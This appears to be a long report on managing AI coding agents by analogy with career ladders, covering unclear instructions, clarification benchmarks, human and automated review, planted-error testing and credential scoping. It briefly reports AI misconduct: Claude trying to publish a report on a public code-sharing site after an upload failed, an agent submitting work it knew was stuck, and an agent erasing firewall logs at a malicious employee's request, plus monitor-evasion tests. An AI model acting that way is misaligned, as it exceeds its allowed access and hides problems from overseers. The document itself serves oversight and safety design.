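Totals don't help when the danger comes from how changes combine. Suppose one agent lets customers add a second email address, and another lets them reset their passwords through it. A third removes the step that confirms new addresses, because customers find it annoying. Each change is small and easy to reverse, but together they let anyone who gets into a customer's account for a minute add their own address, reset the password and lock the customer out.

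On the blog's ladder, the mid-level engineer who owns the whole feature would be responsible for noticing this. If three agents make the changes under separate junior-level permissions, nobody will have that responsibility unless the company explicitly assigns it to someone.

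## How agents handle unclear instructions

An agent can stay within its scope and still build the wrong thing because the request was vague. Career ladders grade workers on how they handle ambiguity, which is how much of the goal or method the employer leaves them to decide.

An IC1 at Dropbox works on "problems with defined solutions", asks questions to clarify expectations, and escalates when stuck. Two levels up, Dropbox's *IC3 Data Engineer* describes someone who can "independently identify the right solutions to solve ambiguous, open-ended problems" and who follows the spirit of the requirements as well as the letter. But the IC3 engineer still goes to the manager for help with decisions about deliverables or priorities, and the wording is almost the same as for the IC1. Promotion therefore adds more freedom over how to solve a problem than over which problem to solve first.

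The federal system grades ambiguity mainly through its "guidelines" factor, which Graduate School USA's *The 9 Factors That Define Federal Job Classification* defines as the availability of work instructions and the judgement needed to interpret or adapt them. It can be hard to say when instructions are available. OPM describes an appeal by analysts who checked contractors' price estimates for building and repairing ships. They disputed their level on this factor because they didn't use data from earlier contracts, saying the contracts were out of date and at another location, and that it was quicker to work without them. The guidelines have a gap if the contracts are out of date, but not if they are only inconvenient to use. An agent makes a similar mistake when it asks a person about something it could have read in the code.

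### Unclear goal, method and authority

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clear out the old customer accounts". The goal is unclear, because "old" could mean one year without a login or five, and "clear out" could mean archive or delete. The method is unclear too, since the agent could write its own script or use the database's archiving tool. The manager's authority may also be unclear, because the finance team might need those accounts for an audit and the manager might have no right to order their removal.

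A company might trust an agent with one of these and not the others. When the method is unclear, an agent can often work it out by reading the code and trying things in a test copy, though, as with the email addresses, a bad choice of method can pass every test. When the goal is unclear, the agent usually needs information that only a person has. Greater coding skill won't reveal that a script archives the wrong accounts, because the script can still run without errors.

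Unclear authority differs from an unclear method or goal because somebody has to decide whether to give permission, and an agent that guesses "yes" has given it to itself. A sensible starting point is to let the agent choose the method, have it ask about the goal when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and have it stop whenever its authority is unclear. The agent also has to notice when a choice of method raises a question of authority, such as when the easiest method would change another team's service.

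### Who makes the decisions now

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

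This is roughly the division between goal and method, although Anthropic counts choosing an approach as planning. The figures measure who made the decisions but not who would have made them better. People may do the planning themselves because agents do it badly, or just because people know what they want.

Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. So an agent that works out the goal for itself also tends to take more actions between check-ins, and a wrong guess about the goal can lead to more damage before the user next checks in.

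Clear instructions seem to help. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, but the classifier's expertise ratings depended partly on how precisely people framed their directions, so the comparison can't separate knowing a subject from giving clear instructions about it. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and it excluded non-interactive sessions, where an agent may have nobody to ask.

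### How often Claude stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026. It covered a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, as well as Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when Claude stopped. Claude classified the data, including how complex each task was and why work stopped, and the researchers could not check the underlying records by hand because of privacy rules. The findings on clarification come from about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, overwhelmingly software work, so they may not hold for other products or jobs.

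Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | What was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Mostly method |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about the system |
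| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Mostly goal |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access, and sometimes authority |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Authority |

The last column is an interpretation and not part of Anthropic's analysis. If it is about right, Claude asked about methods more often than about goals, even though questions about methods are the ones an agent can most often answer itself. But the choice between approaches can depend on an unstated goal, such as whether the customer cares more about speed or cost.

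Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which is a good sign, and Anthropic takes it as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. A larger gap is that usage data don't show the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. To count those, researchers need tasks where they know what information is missing.

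### Experiments that remove information

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real software problems, which an AI model rewrote with much of the detail removed. A second model, given the full description, played the user. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask questions, it failed to ask on 44% of the vague versions and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When it was told that asking was critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything when told the same, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however the instructions were worded. These models are now old, but the experiment showed that noticing missing information is a separate skill from writing code.

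In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information about goals, constraints, inputs or context from 285 task variants. They found that vague wording could be harder for agents than a missing detail. Phrases like "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while a complete gap was sometimes easier to notice. Authority is not one of their four categories, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent would notice when it lacks permission.

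*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the gaps in the instructions harder to find. Each of its 300 software and database tasks has three to five gaps, and many appear only once the agent has started exploring. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but found 11% when it could read only the task description. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to ask all its questions before work starts.

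*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, and its software passed every test on 67% of the tasks.

| Experiment and model | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | All details given |
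|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, two details removed, Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 81% | 100% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In the first three rows, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so those rows aren't directly comparable with the last two. In every row, though, agents that ask questions regain only part of the performance lost to missing details.

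HiL-Bench scores are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has a 35% chance of asking about each of four independent gaps, it resolves all four only 1.5% of the time. With a 90% chance per gap, it resolves all four 66% of the time.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' current *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, while GPT-5.4 scores 9.7. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. If so, Fable 5.2's success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 26% to 77%, and a company will usually want the first attempt to work. The test's instructions to the agent also state that a knowledgeable person is available.

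Agents seem less inclined to ask in some other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of the information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%, even though users left requirements unsaid most often in these tasks. On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first, but in only 16% when the user told them to act. This is an encouraging sign that agents respect limits on their authority, since they mostly followed an explicit instruction to check, but it doesn't show what they would do if nobody had said whether they could act.

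People's answers can also be wrong. In PersonaCUABench, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and agents that received such answers scored half as well as the others. Agents may also misunderstand correct answers. Li and colleagues found that this happened with 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

### When to ask

The timing of a question also matters, and its effect depends on whether the agent is missing the goal or some other detail. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at set points during a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents that knew it from the start (80%). Success fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work, and agents that learned it after 70% did no better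 than those that never learned it. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway through. Some of these results come from as few as five combinations of task and model.

In the same study, three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal is unclear, asking halfway through is far too late.

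HiL-Bench found that agents have to explore before they can see the gaps in their instructions. An agent can explore by reading and still ask its questions before it changes anything. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking. Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

An agent also needs to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. In the simplest case, it should ask when

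*chance of guessing wrong* × *cost of a wrong guess* > *cost of asking*

Suppose a wrong guess leads to 180 minutes of rework and a question takes five minutes of a colleague's time. If the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, guessing adds an average of 36 minutes of rework, so it should ask. At 2%, the average is 3.6 minutes, so it should guess and carry on. The break-even point is 5/180, or about 2.8%.

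Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of this rule in *Value of Information*. Their agent lists possible meanings of the request, estimates how likely each one is, and simulates the answers to a question. It then estimates how much an answer would improve its decision on average, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The simple rule is the special case in which the answer always prevents the mistake. If answers prevent only half the mistakes, the break-even point in the example doubles to 5.6%.

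The rule also explains why asking about everything is a poor policy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent that weighs each question this way, and it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The selective agent also did slightly better than one that always asked.

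The harm from a wrong guess and the burden of a question both depend on the situation. If someone can undo a wrong guess in ten minutes, the agent should guess unless it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. A question asked at night may hold up work until morning. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) measures the burden of questions by adding penalties for those that are demanding or avoidable, since a simple count treats a yes-or-no question the same as a request to write a specification.

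Cases where an agent's authority to act is unclear should be an exception to the rule. An agent that is 98% sure it may delete the accounts still doesn't have permission. Not asking may save someone five minutes, but a wrong deletion could harm other people.

### What to measure for each level

To set an agent's level for ambiguous work, a company needs three measurements for each task class. Missed questions are the share of important gaps in its instructions that the agent didn't ask about. Needless questions are the share of its questions that it could have answered itself or whose answers wouldn't have changed the work. Harm from wrong assumptions is the total rework, lost money and damage to customers caused by the agent's bad guesses.

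Companies can observe an agent's needless questions directly, but the questions it should have asked and didn't are harder to find. One way to find them is to copy the experiments by removing a detail from finished tasks and running the agent again. Reviewers can also record whether each correction they make came from a wrong assumption.

The harm needs to be measured separately because a single score can mislead. HiL-Bench combines missed and needless questions into one score, Ask-F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent asks about and the share of its questions that are relevant. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of a task's five gaps scores 14.5%. An agent that asks two questions, both relevant, scores 57% even though it resolves only two of the five gaps.

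Using the times from the earlier example, the first agent's 50 questions take 250 minutes and its one missed gap adds 180, for a total of 430. The second agent's questions take only 10 minutes, but its three missed gaps add 540, for a total of 550. The first agent therefore takes less time overall, despite its much worse score. In practice, anyone who had to answer 50 questions would probably stop reading them carefully, and the advantage would disappear. A company should use its own times for this comparison.

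### The agent's estimate of its own uncertainty

The rule's weak point is that the agent usually estimates its own chance of guessing wrong. An agent that puts the chance at 2% when it is really 20% won't ask for help when it most needs it, and its guesses will do ten times as much harm as it expects.

Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models they tested mostly held wrong beliefs with confidence, so giving them a way to ask barely changed how they failed. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognized that it was stuck, but in 45% of one category of its failures, it noted this in its reasoning and submitted the work anyway. Better estimates of their own uncertainty would help the GPT models but wouldn't fix these Claude failures, because Claude had already recognized the problem.

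*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) shows how hard it is to prevent both misreadings and needless questions by having agents label their assumptions. Its agents turned engineers' written briefs into specifications for design software. Letting them ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings but also produced 45 questions on briefs that were already complete. Restricting questions to items the agents had labelled as assumed removed the needless questions, but it also lost three correct results because the agents didn't ask about items they had themselves labelled.

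The agents' written notes were somewhat useful for identifying wrong specifications. Agents noted an assumption in five of the six wrong specifications and in 19 of the 41 right ones. Specifications with such a note were wrong about 21% of the time (5 of 24), and those without one about 4% of the time (1 of 23). If a wrong guess wastes 180 minutes and a question takes five, asking would save time on average even at the 4% rate, but that rate is based on a single error, which is too little evidence to set a policy on.

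Training may help agents handle unclear instructions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones, and it got better at both asking questions and completing tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about recognizing missing information, though the researchers tested it on only 30 tasks in each domain.

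Until an agent's estimates have a good record, a company can use its own figures instead. It has to measure the share of the agent's guesses that were wrong. If reviewers find that wrong assumptions caused 20% of the agent's failures on vague feature requests, the company can't use that figure, because it leaves out the guesses that turned out fine. Once it has the right rate, the company can require the agent to ask a question wherever the rate is above the break-even point, and let it ask more often than required but not less.

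This rate is an average, so the agent will ask some needless questions about easy requests and fail to ask about some unusual ones. A form with required fields is simpler for details that matter every time, such as which accounts to delete. The software doesn't start the agent until a person has filled in every field, however confident the agent is.

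## Who checks the work, and when

Questions and required fields prevent some mistakes before an agent starts. Somebody has to review the agent's work to find the rest, either before or after it takes effect.

On human career ladders, review loosens as people move up. On the SFIA Foundation's scale, work is reviewed closely at level 1 and "reviewed at agreed milestones" at level 3. The autonomy entries for levels 4 to 6 don't mention review.

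The federal factor "supervisory controls" follows a similar order. At Level 2-2, according to OPM, the supervisor checks both the finished work and the methods. At Level 2-3, the supervisor still evaluates the finished work but doesn't usually review the methods in detail. At Level 2-4, the supervisor checks only whether the overall result is workable and meets its purpose. At Level 2-5, the results are normally accepted "without significant change".

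One condition in Level 2-2 would suit agents. The supervisor reviews the work more closely when an assignment is difficult and the employee hasn't done a similar one before, so a good record on one kind of task doesn't reduce the checking on another.

Light review doesn't prove high standing, though. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Digest of Significant Classification Decisions and Opinions* (1998) describes an employee who asked for Level 2-5 because his supervisor usually didn't review his work. OPM agreed that he worked quite independently, but found his assignments too limited in scope for that level. An agent may likewise go unchecked only because its work can't do much harm.

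### Senior engineers still need approval

In many software teams, even senior engineers can't change code without someone else's approval. At Google, reviewers look at essentially every change before it enters the shared code, whoever wrote it. According to Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, at least one reviewer must be an owner of that part of the code, whereas Microsoft leaves such rules to its teams. An engineer who becomes an owner at Google can approve other people's changes but still needs a reviewer for their own.

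A company that promotes an agent to merging without review may be giving it a freedom its best engineers don't have. Letting the agent approve changes is a separate and possibly riskier decision. If one copy of an agent approves another copy's change, the second approval on record may not reflect an independent judgment.

### Five ways to review an agent

A company can check an agent's work at several points, and each check misses something.

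| Form of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A dangerous command before it runs | Harm from many steps that each look harmless | An interruption at every step |
| Approval of a plan | A wrong goal or approach before work starts | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it | A few minutes per task, and a wait |
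| Approval of the finished change | Errors in the code before it is live | Anything else the agent did while working | Reading time, which grows with the change |
| Sampling | Common faults, and roughly how common they are | Most individual faults | Reading time for the sample |
| Later audit | Patterns across many changes, and faults that take months to appear | The chance to prevent the harm | Detailed records, and time to investigate |

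If a manager asks an agent to clear out old customer accounts and its plan begins "delete every account with no login for a year," the manager can see from that line that the goal is wrong. The same mistake is much harder to spot in a finished script, where it may be a single number.

Other problems never appear in the plan or the finished code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude, after failing to upload a report to a company drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check on each action stopped it. A reviewer who saw only the resulting pull request would have had no reason to suspect the attempt.

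An audit is the check most likely to find harm from a combination of changes, such as the three that together let a stranger take over a customer's account. Each of those changes is reasonable by itself, so each could pass every other check on the list.

### How people use approval prompts

In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

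Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt. But some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they disliked. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

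By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. These rates don't prove that users were careless with prompts or careful with plans. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe, and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

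Anthropic used this result to justify making the classifier the default in its product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, and people may take more care with their own database. Still, if real users were three times as alert, they would approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different things. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

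A person's approval is probably worth most when prompts are rare. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, lets many commands run under fixed rules or in an isolated environment and sends the rest to a classifier. The classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and returns a reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats. This leaves them fewer prompts to read, though a low interruption rate doesn't measure safety.

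### When there is more code than reviewers can read

Reviewers of finished changes have a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

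The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
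| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review and handled the extra work by approving it without comment.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by noticeably more bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had found little that mattered. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems, so the results can rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories, which makes it a favourable case.

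After the June 2025 announcement, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Either way, a company that expects AI to save time writing code has to allow time for reviewing it.

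Review of public code is uneven too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories for AI research and development. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was only about 50% before such agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

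In another set of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of how a career ladder is supposed to work.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had told staff after a series of outages that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon's statement calls the reports of new approval requirements "false". *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats both the report and Amazon's denial.

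The accounts also differ on what caused the outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document that named AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

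Amazon may have discussed a sign-off rule, or added checks without calling them a sign-off rule, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the rule took effect. Other companies shouldn't cite it as a precedent.

A senior engineer who reviews AI-assisted changes may recognize a risk that a junior one doesn't, but requiring this review gives more reading to the people with the least time for it. Someone also has to know which changes count as AI-assisted. If Amazon's account is right, a rule limited to AI-written code would have missed its one AI-related outage, because the AI gave advice but didn't write the code. A rule based on what the change affects, such as the checkout page, avoids that problem.

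Extra approval can also be a formality. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, which found that approval by outside boards delayed releases without reducing failed changes. An owner who knows the code could do better than an outside board if they have time to read the change.

### How much a sample finds

When people can't read everything, a company can have them check a random sample. The chance of catching at least one fault in *n* outputs is

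1 − (1 − *f* × *s* × *d*)^*n*

Here *f* is the share of outputs with a fault, *s* is the share that reviewers check, and *d* is the chance that a reviewer notices a fault in an output they check. The chance that any one output has a fault that a reviewer notices is *fsd*, so the chance that reviewers notice no faults in *n* outputs is (1 − *fsd*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are faulty, and reviewers check a random 10% of all outputs and catch half the faults in those they check. A thousand outputs would contain ten faults on average, but the reviewers would have only about a 39% chance of catching even one. The agent would have to produce about 6,000 outputs for that chance to reach 95%.

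The table keeps the fault rate at 1% and the number of outputs at 1,000. It includes the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's experiment for comparison, although spotting a dangerous command isn't the same as spotting a fault in code.

| Share checked | Chance of noticing a fault | Chance of finding at least one | Faults missed, out of 10 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.6% | 13% | 9.9 |
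| 10% | 50% | 39% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 63% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 13.6% | 74% | 8.6 |
| 100% | 50% | 99% | 5.0 |

The number of faults found depends as much on how attentive reviewers are as on how many outputs they check. Reviewers who notice half the faults in what they check would find as many by checking 27% of the outputs as inattentive reviewers find by checking all of them. If each review takes ten minutes, that is 45 hours of work instead of 167. A company that doubles the number of reviews will find no more faults if the extra load halves the chance of noticing each one.

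The formula assumes that faults are unrelated, but an agent's faults often won't be. Suppose all ten faults have the same cause, and there is an even chance that the reviewers can't recognize that kind of mistake. The chance of finding one in a 10% sample then drops from 39% to 32%. With every output checked, it drops from 99% to 50%, which is the most these reviewers can achieve. Adding a reviewer with different expertise might raise that limit.

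Sampling also lets most faults take effect, so the company still needs a check before actions such as deleting customer records. Where sampling is acceptable, the company should pick outputs at random after the agent has finished, and sample a larger share from task classes where a fault would do more harm.

### Planted errors

The formula is no use without a realistic value for *d*, and reviewers' ordinary records don't supply one. If reviewers find nothing wrong for a month, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

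*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of AI agents' code. As people spent longer using the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Fading attention could explain both changes, but so could improvements in the agents' work or people learning to give them more suitable tasks.

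A company can tell these explanations apart by planting errors. It prepares changes with known faults, mixes them with the agent's real work and counts how many the reviewers find. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command is a version of this with a single error.

Suppose reviewers find 20 of 50 planted faults, a detection rate of about 40%. If they also find eight real faults in a sample of 400 outputs, the agent's apparent fault rate is 2%. But those eight are only about 40% of the real faults, so the sample probably contains around 20, and the true rate is closer to 5%. This matters when promotion depends on the correction rate, because an inattentive reviewer can lower that rate without the agent improving.

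Fifty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the test can reveal reviewers who have nearly stopped looking but not a small decline. The result also depends on which faults are planted. Reviewers who catch missing commas may still approve a script that archives the wrong accounts, so the planted faults should resemble past mistakes that did real damage.

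Planted errors must never take effect. Anthropic's testers saw altered text, and approving it did not run anything dangerous. For code, a company could plant faults only in a test copy, or have software refuse to merge a marked change even after a reviewer approves it. The reviewer must not be able to see the mark.

Reviewers should know that the company plants errors in the work they check, but not when. Some will resent it, and each planted error takes time they could have spent on real work. Knowing that an error may have been planted could also make them read more carefully. The measured catch rate would then apply to review with planted errors, so the company should keep planting them if it wants to rely on that rate.

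### AI reviewers

AI reviewers don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But the classifier missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of coding sessions, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

These tests measure whether AI can recognize a dangerous action, not whether it can judge if a code change does what the customer wanted. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers, according to He and colleagues, and developers seem wary of them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% to 23% let it write review comments autonomously. When AI commented on changes they were reviewing,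 89% checked whether the comments were valid. That checking takes time, and the survey doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the burden of extra pull requests.

A reviewer's detection rate means little without the share of safe actions it blocks, because a reviewer that blocks everything catches every fault but is useless. Anthropic doesn't give that share for its experiment. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistakes.

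In Anthropic's experiment, the human and AI reviewers mostly didn't cover for each other. The AI classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those. If the two had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people as well.

The overlap could be worse when an AI model reviews work by a copy of itself, since both may misread a request in the same way. If the author took "old" accounts to mean one year without a login, a reviewer with the same assumption will find nothing wrong with the script. It may help to use a different model as the reviewer, or to show the reviewer the original request before the author's interpretation. The company can test either arrangement with the same planted errors it uses for people, and have people check a random sample of the changes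 the AI reviewer approved.

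## What an agent can reach

An agent can't delete a database it can't reach, even if reviewers fail to catch the attempt. Its access depends largely on its credentials, such as passwords and API tokens, which are strings of characters a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. Credentials limit the damage an agent can do, whatever level the company has assigned it.

### How companies grant access to staff

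Companies usually grant access by role. Each role comes with a standard set of permissions, so a new database administrator can do the job from the first day. GitLab's 200 to 250 access roles work this way. Roles tend to grant more access than the principle of least privilege allows, because that principle limits people to what their current task needs, while a role has to cover everything a person might do in a year.

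Temporary elevation gives an engineer extra access for a limited time. For example, an engineer who can normally only read the customer database asks for permission to change it, gives a reason, and receives a credential that stops working after an hour. For the most dangerous actions, such as erasing customer records, a company can require a second person to approve the request.

None of these methods depends on seniority. A junior engineer who is on call for a week may hold rights over the production servers for that week, because they have to fix whatever breaks. A principal engineer who designs systems for several teams may have no production rights at all, because the job doesn't involve changing live servers. Someone who stole that principal engineer's password would get design documents but not customer data.

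### Setting up access for an agent

Two official documents from May 2026 give detailed advice on access for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Together, the documents cover most of the decisions a company has to make.

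An organization first has to decide whether an agent logs in as itself or as the person who started it. Both documents recommend giving the agent its own identity. If an engineer shares her login with an agent, the records will show that she deleted a table even if the agent did it. IMDA also recommends recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Current login systems make this difficult because they typically assume a single person behind each account. They have trouble with an agent that serves several people with different rights, or one that starts other agents.

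The company then needs a list of the credentials the agent can use, including those nobody meant to give it. An agent running on an engineer's laptop can often read the engineer's files, some of which may contain passwords or tokens.

Credentials should also expire. The data-privacy company Terminal 3, one of IMDA's case studies, has an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a credential for that cycle only, which specifies the employee records the agent can access and the most it can transfer. An agent that needs a credential for ten minutes a week needs it for less than nine of the 8,760 hours in a year. Limiting the credential to those minutes would cut the time in which a leaked copy works by 99.9%, though it would give no protection during them.

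The next decision is which actions the credential allows. Reading, changing and deleting should be separate permissions, and the system that receives the request should enforce them. Dodds (2026) calls an instruction in the agent's prompt "a request, not a guardrail" in *AI agent guardrails for your team, without killing autonomy*, a post on the blog of the agent platform Kody.

Sometimes a service doesn't offer a permission as narrow as the agent's task. According to Dodds, Gmail has no permission that lets a program write drafts but not send them. A company can instead put a small program between the agent and the service, which holds the credential and lets the agent only write drafts. A similar program for closing duplicate bug reports could refuse to close more than five per run, so that a confused agent couldn't close 140 overnight.

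The company also has to keep a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot change. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Finally, someone has to answer for what the agent does. IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But someone must still answer for the supervising agent, and a department may contain nobody who knows the agent exists. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a human resources agent that explains the parental leave policy, works out whether an employee qualifies and files the request. If it makes a mistake, the responsibility could lie with human resources, IT, compliance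 or the owner of the leave process. Naming one person in advance avoids a dispute over who is responsible, provided someone updates the name when that person leaves.

### Agents that inherit their user's rights

Suppose a company puts an agent on the lowest level of its ladder, with small, defined tasks and close review. If the chief technology officer starts the agent, it runs under the officer's login and can read salaries, merge code and delete servers. If an intern starts the same agent, it can do almost none of this. The agent's level is the same both times, but its access comes from whoever started it. Access doesn't follow seniority either, so the copy that could do the most damage might be one started by a junior engineer on call.

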